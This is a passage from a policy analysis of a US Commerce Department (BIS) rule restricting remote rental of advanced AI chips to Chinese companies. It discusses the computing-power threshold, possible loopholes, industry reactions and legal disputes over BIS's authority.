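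The result in the fourth row depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. National Law Review describes access for "a company", which suggests a separate threshold for each customer. BIS's summary refers to significant volumes provided to "companies", which could mean a combined total. If the threshold is per customer, the data centre could serve any number of unrelated Chinese customers without a licence, as long as each stayed below 12 million TPP. If it is combined, 24 customers with 32 H100s each would be enough to cross it. BIS should clarify this, because it determines whether the rule limits the size of the largest project or the overall trade.

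The calculation does not include time, because TPP measures speed. Renting 758 H100s for a day crosses the threshold, but renting 757 for a year does not, even though it provides about 365 times as much computation. This gap is less serious than it sounds for a single renter, because 700 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take more than eleven years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The ten unconnected rentals would together take about fourteen months, if the customer could make them work as one cluster.

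BIS could close part of the gap with a second limit in TPP-hours, added up across all providers for each ultimate parent company. Running 12 million TPP for a year comes to about 105 billion TPP-hours, a limit that would let a company rent 7,000 H100s for about 40 days a year. Cloud companies already measure usage to bill for it, but only a central office could add up their reports. BIS could ask customers to certify their totals, as with the small-buyer exception in the 2025 framework, though a customer set on evading the limit would have little reason to be truthful.

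### Reactions to the rule

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. Chinese AI companies tried to secure overseas capacity ahead of the rule.

The case in favour is partly that the new ownership checks provide information. ChinaTalk had already argued that Washington could not know how China was using American computing power without something like a requirement for cloud companies to identify their customers. The checks partly meet that need, even when an operator stays below the threshold and needs no licence.

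The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with drafting the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of the split between agencies over whether to issue it. BIS had been considering tighter controls on the region for more than a year. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* describes an earlier draft that would have restricted shipments to those two countries. At the time, Jensen Huang maintained that there was "no evidence" of diversion.

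The main legal objection is that BIS may lack authority to regulate a service. In earlier guidance, BIS said that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. BIS can answer that its new control applies to the chips and how data centres use them after export. That argument looks stronger for a new shipment than for chips that have been running in Malaysia for two years.

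BIS also says its October 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, because chips could be "for" a Chinese company even if they stayed in a third country. National Law Review objects that the rule did not expressly cover computing services. In 2025, Mondaq reports, BIS called training models for Chinese companies a "red flag" for possible military or weapons uses, which suggested that ordinary rentals remained lawful.

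The disagreement affects the count as well as the operators' liability. If BIS is right, the chips used for those rentals needed licences they did not have, so a count of licences would miss them too. Some of them may become known by 17 February 2027, when the 90-day transition for existing rentals ends. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.
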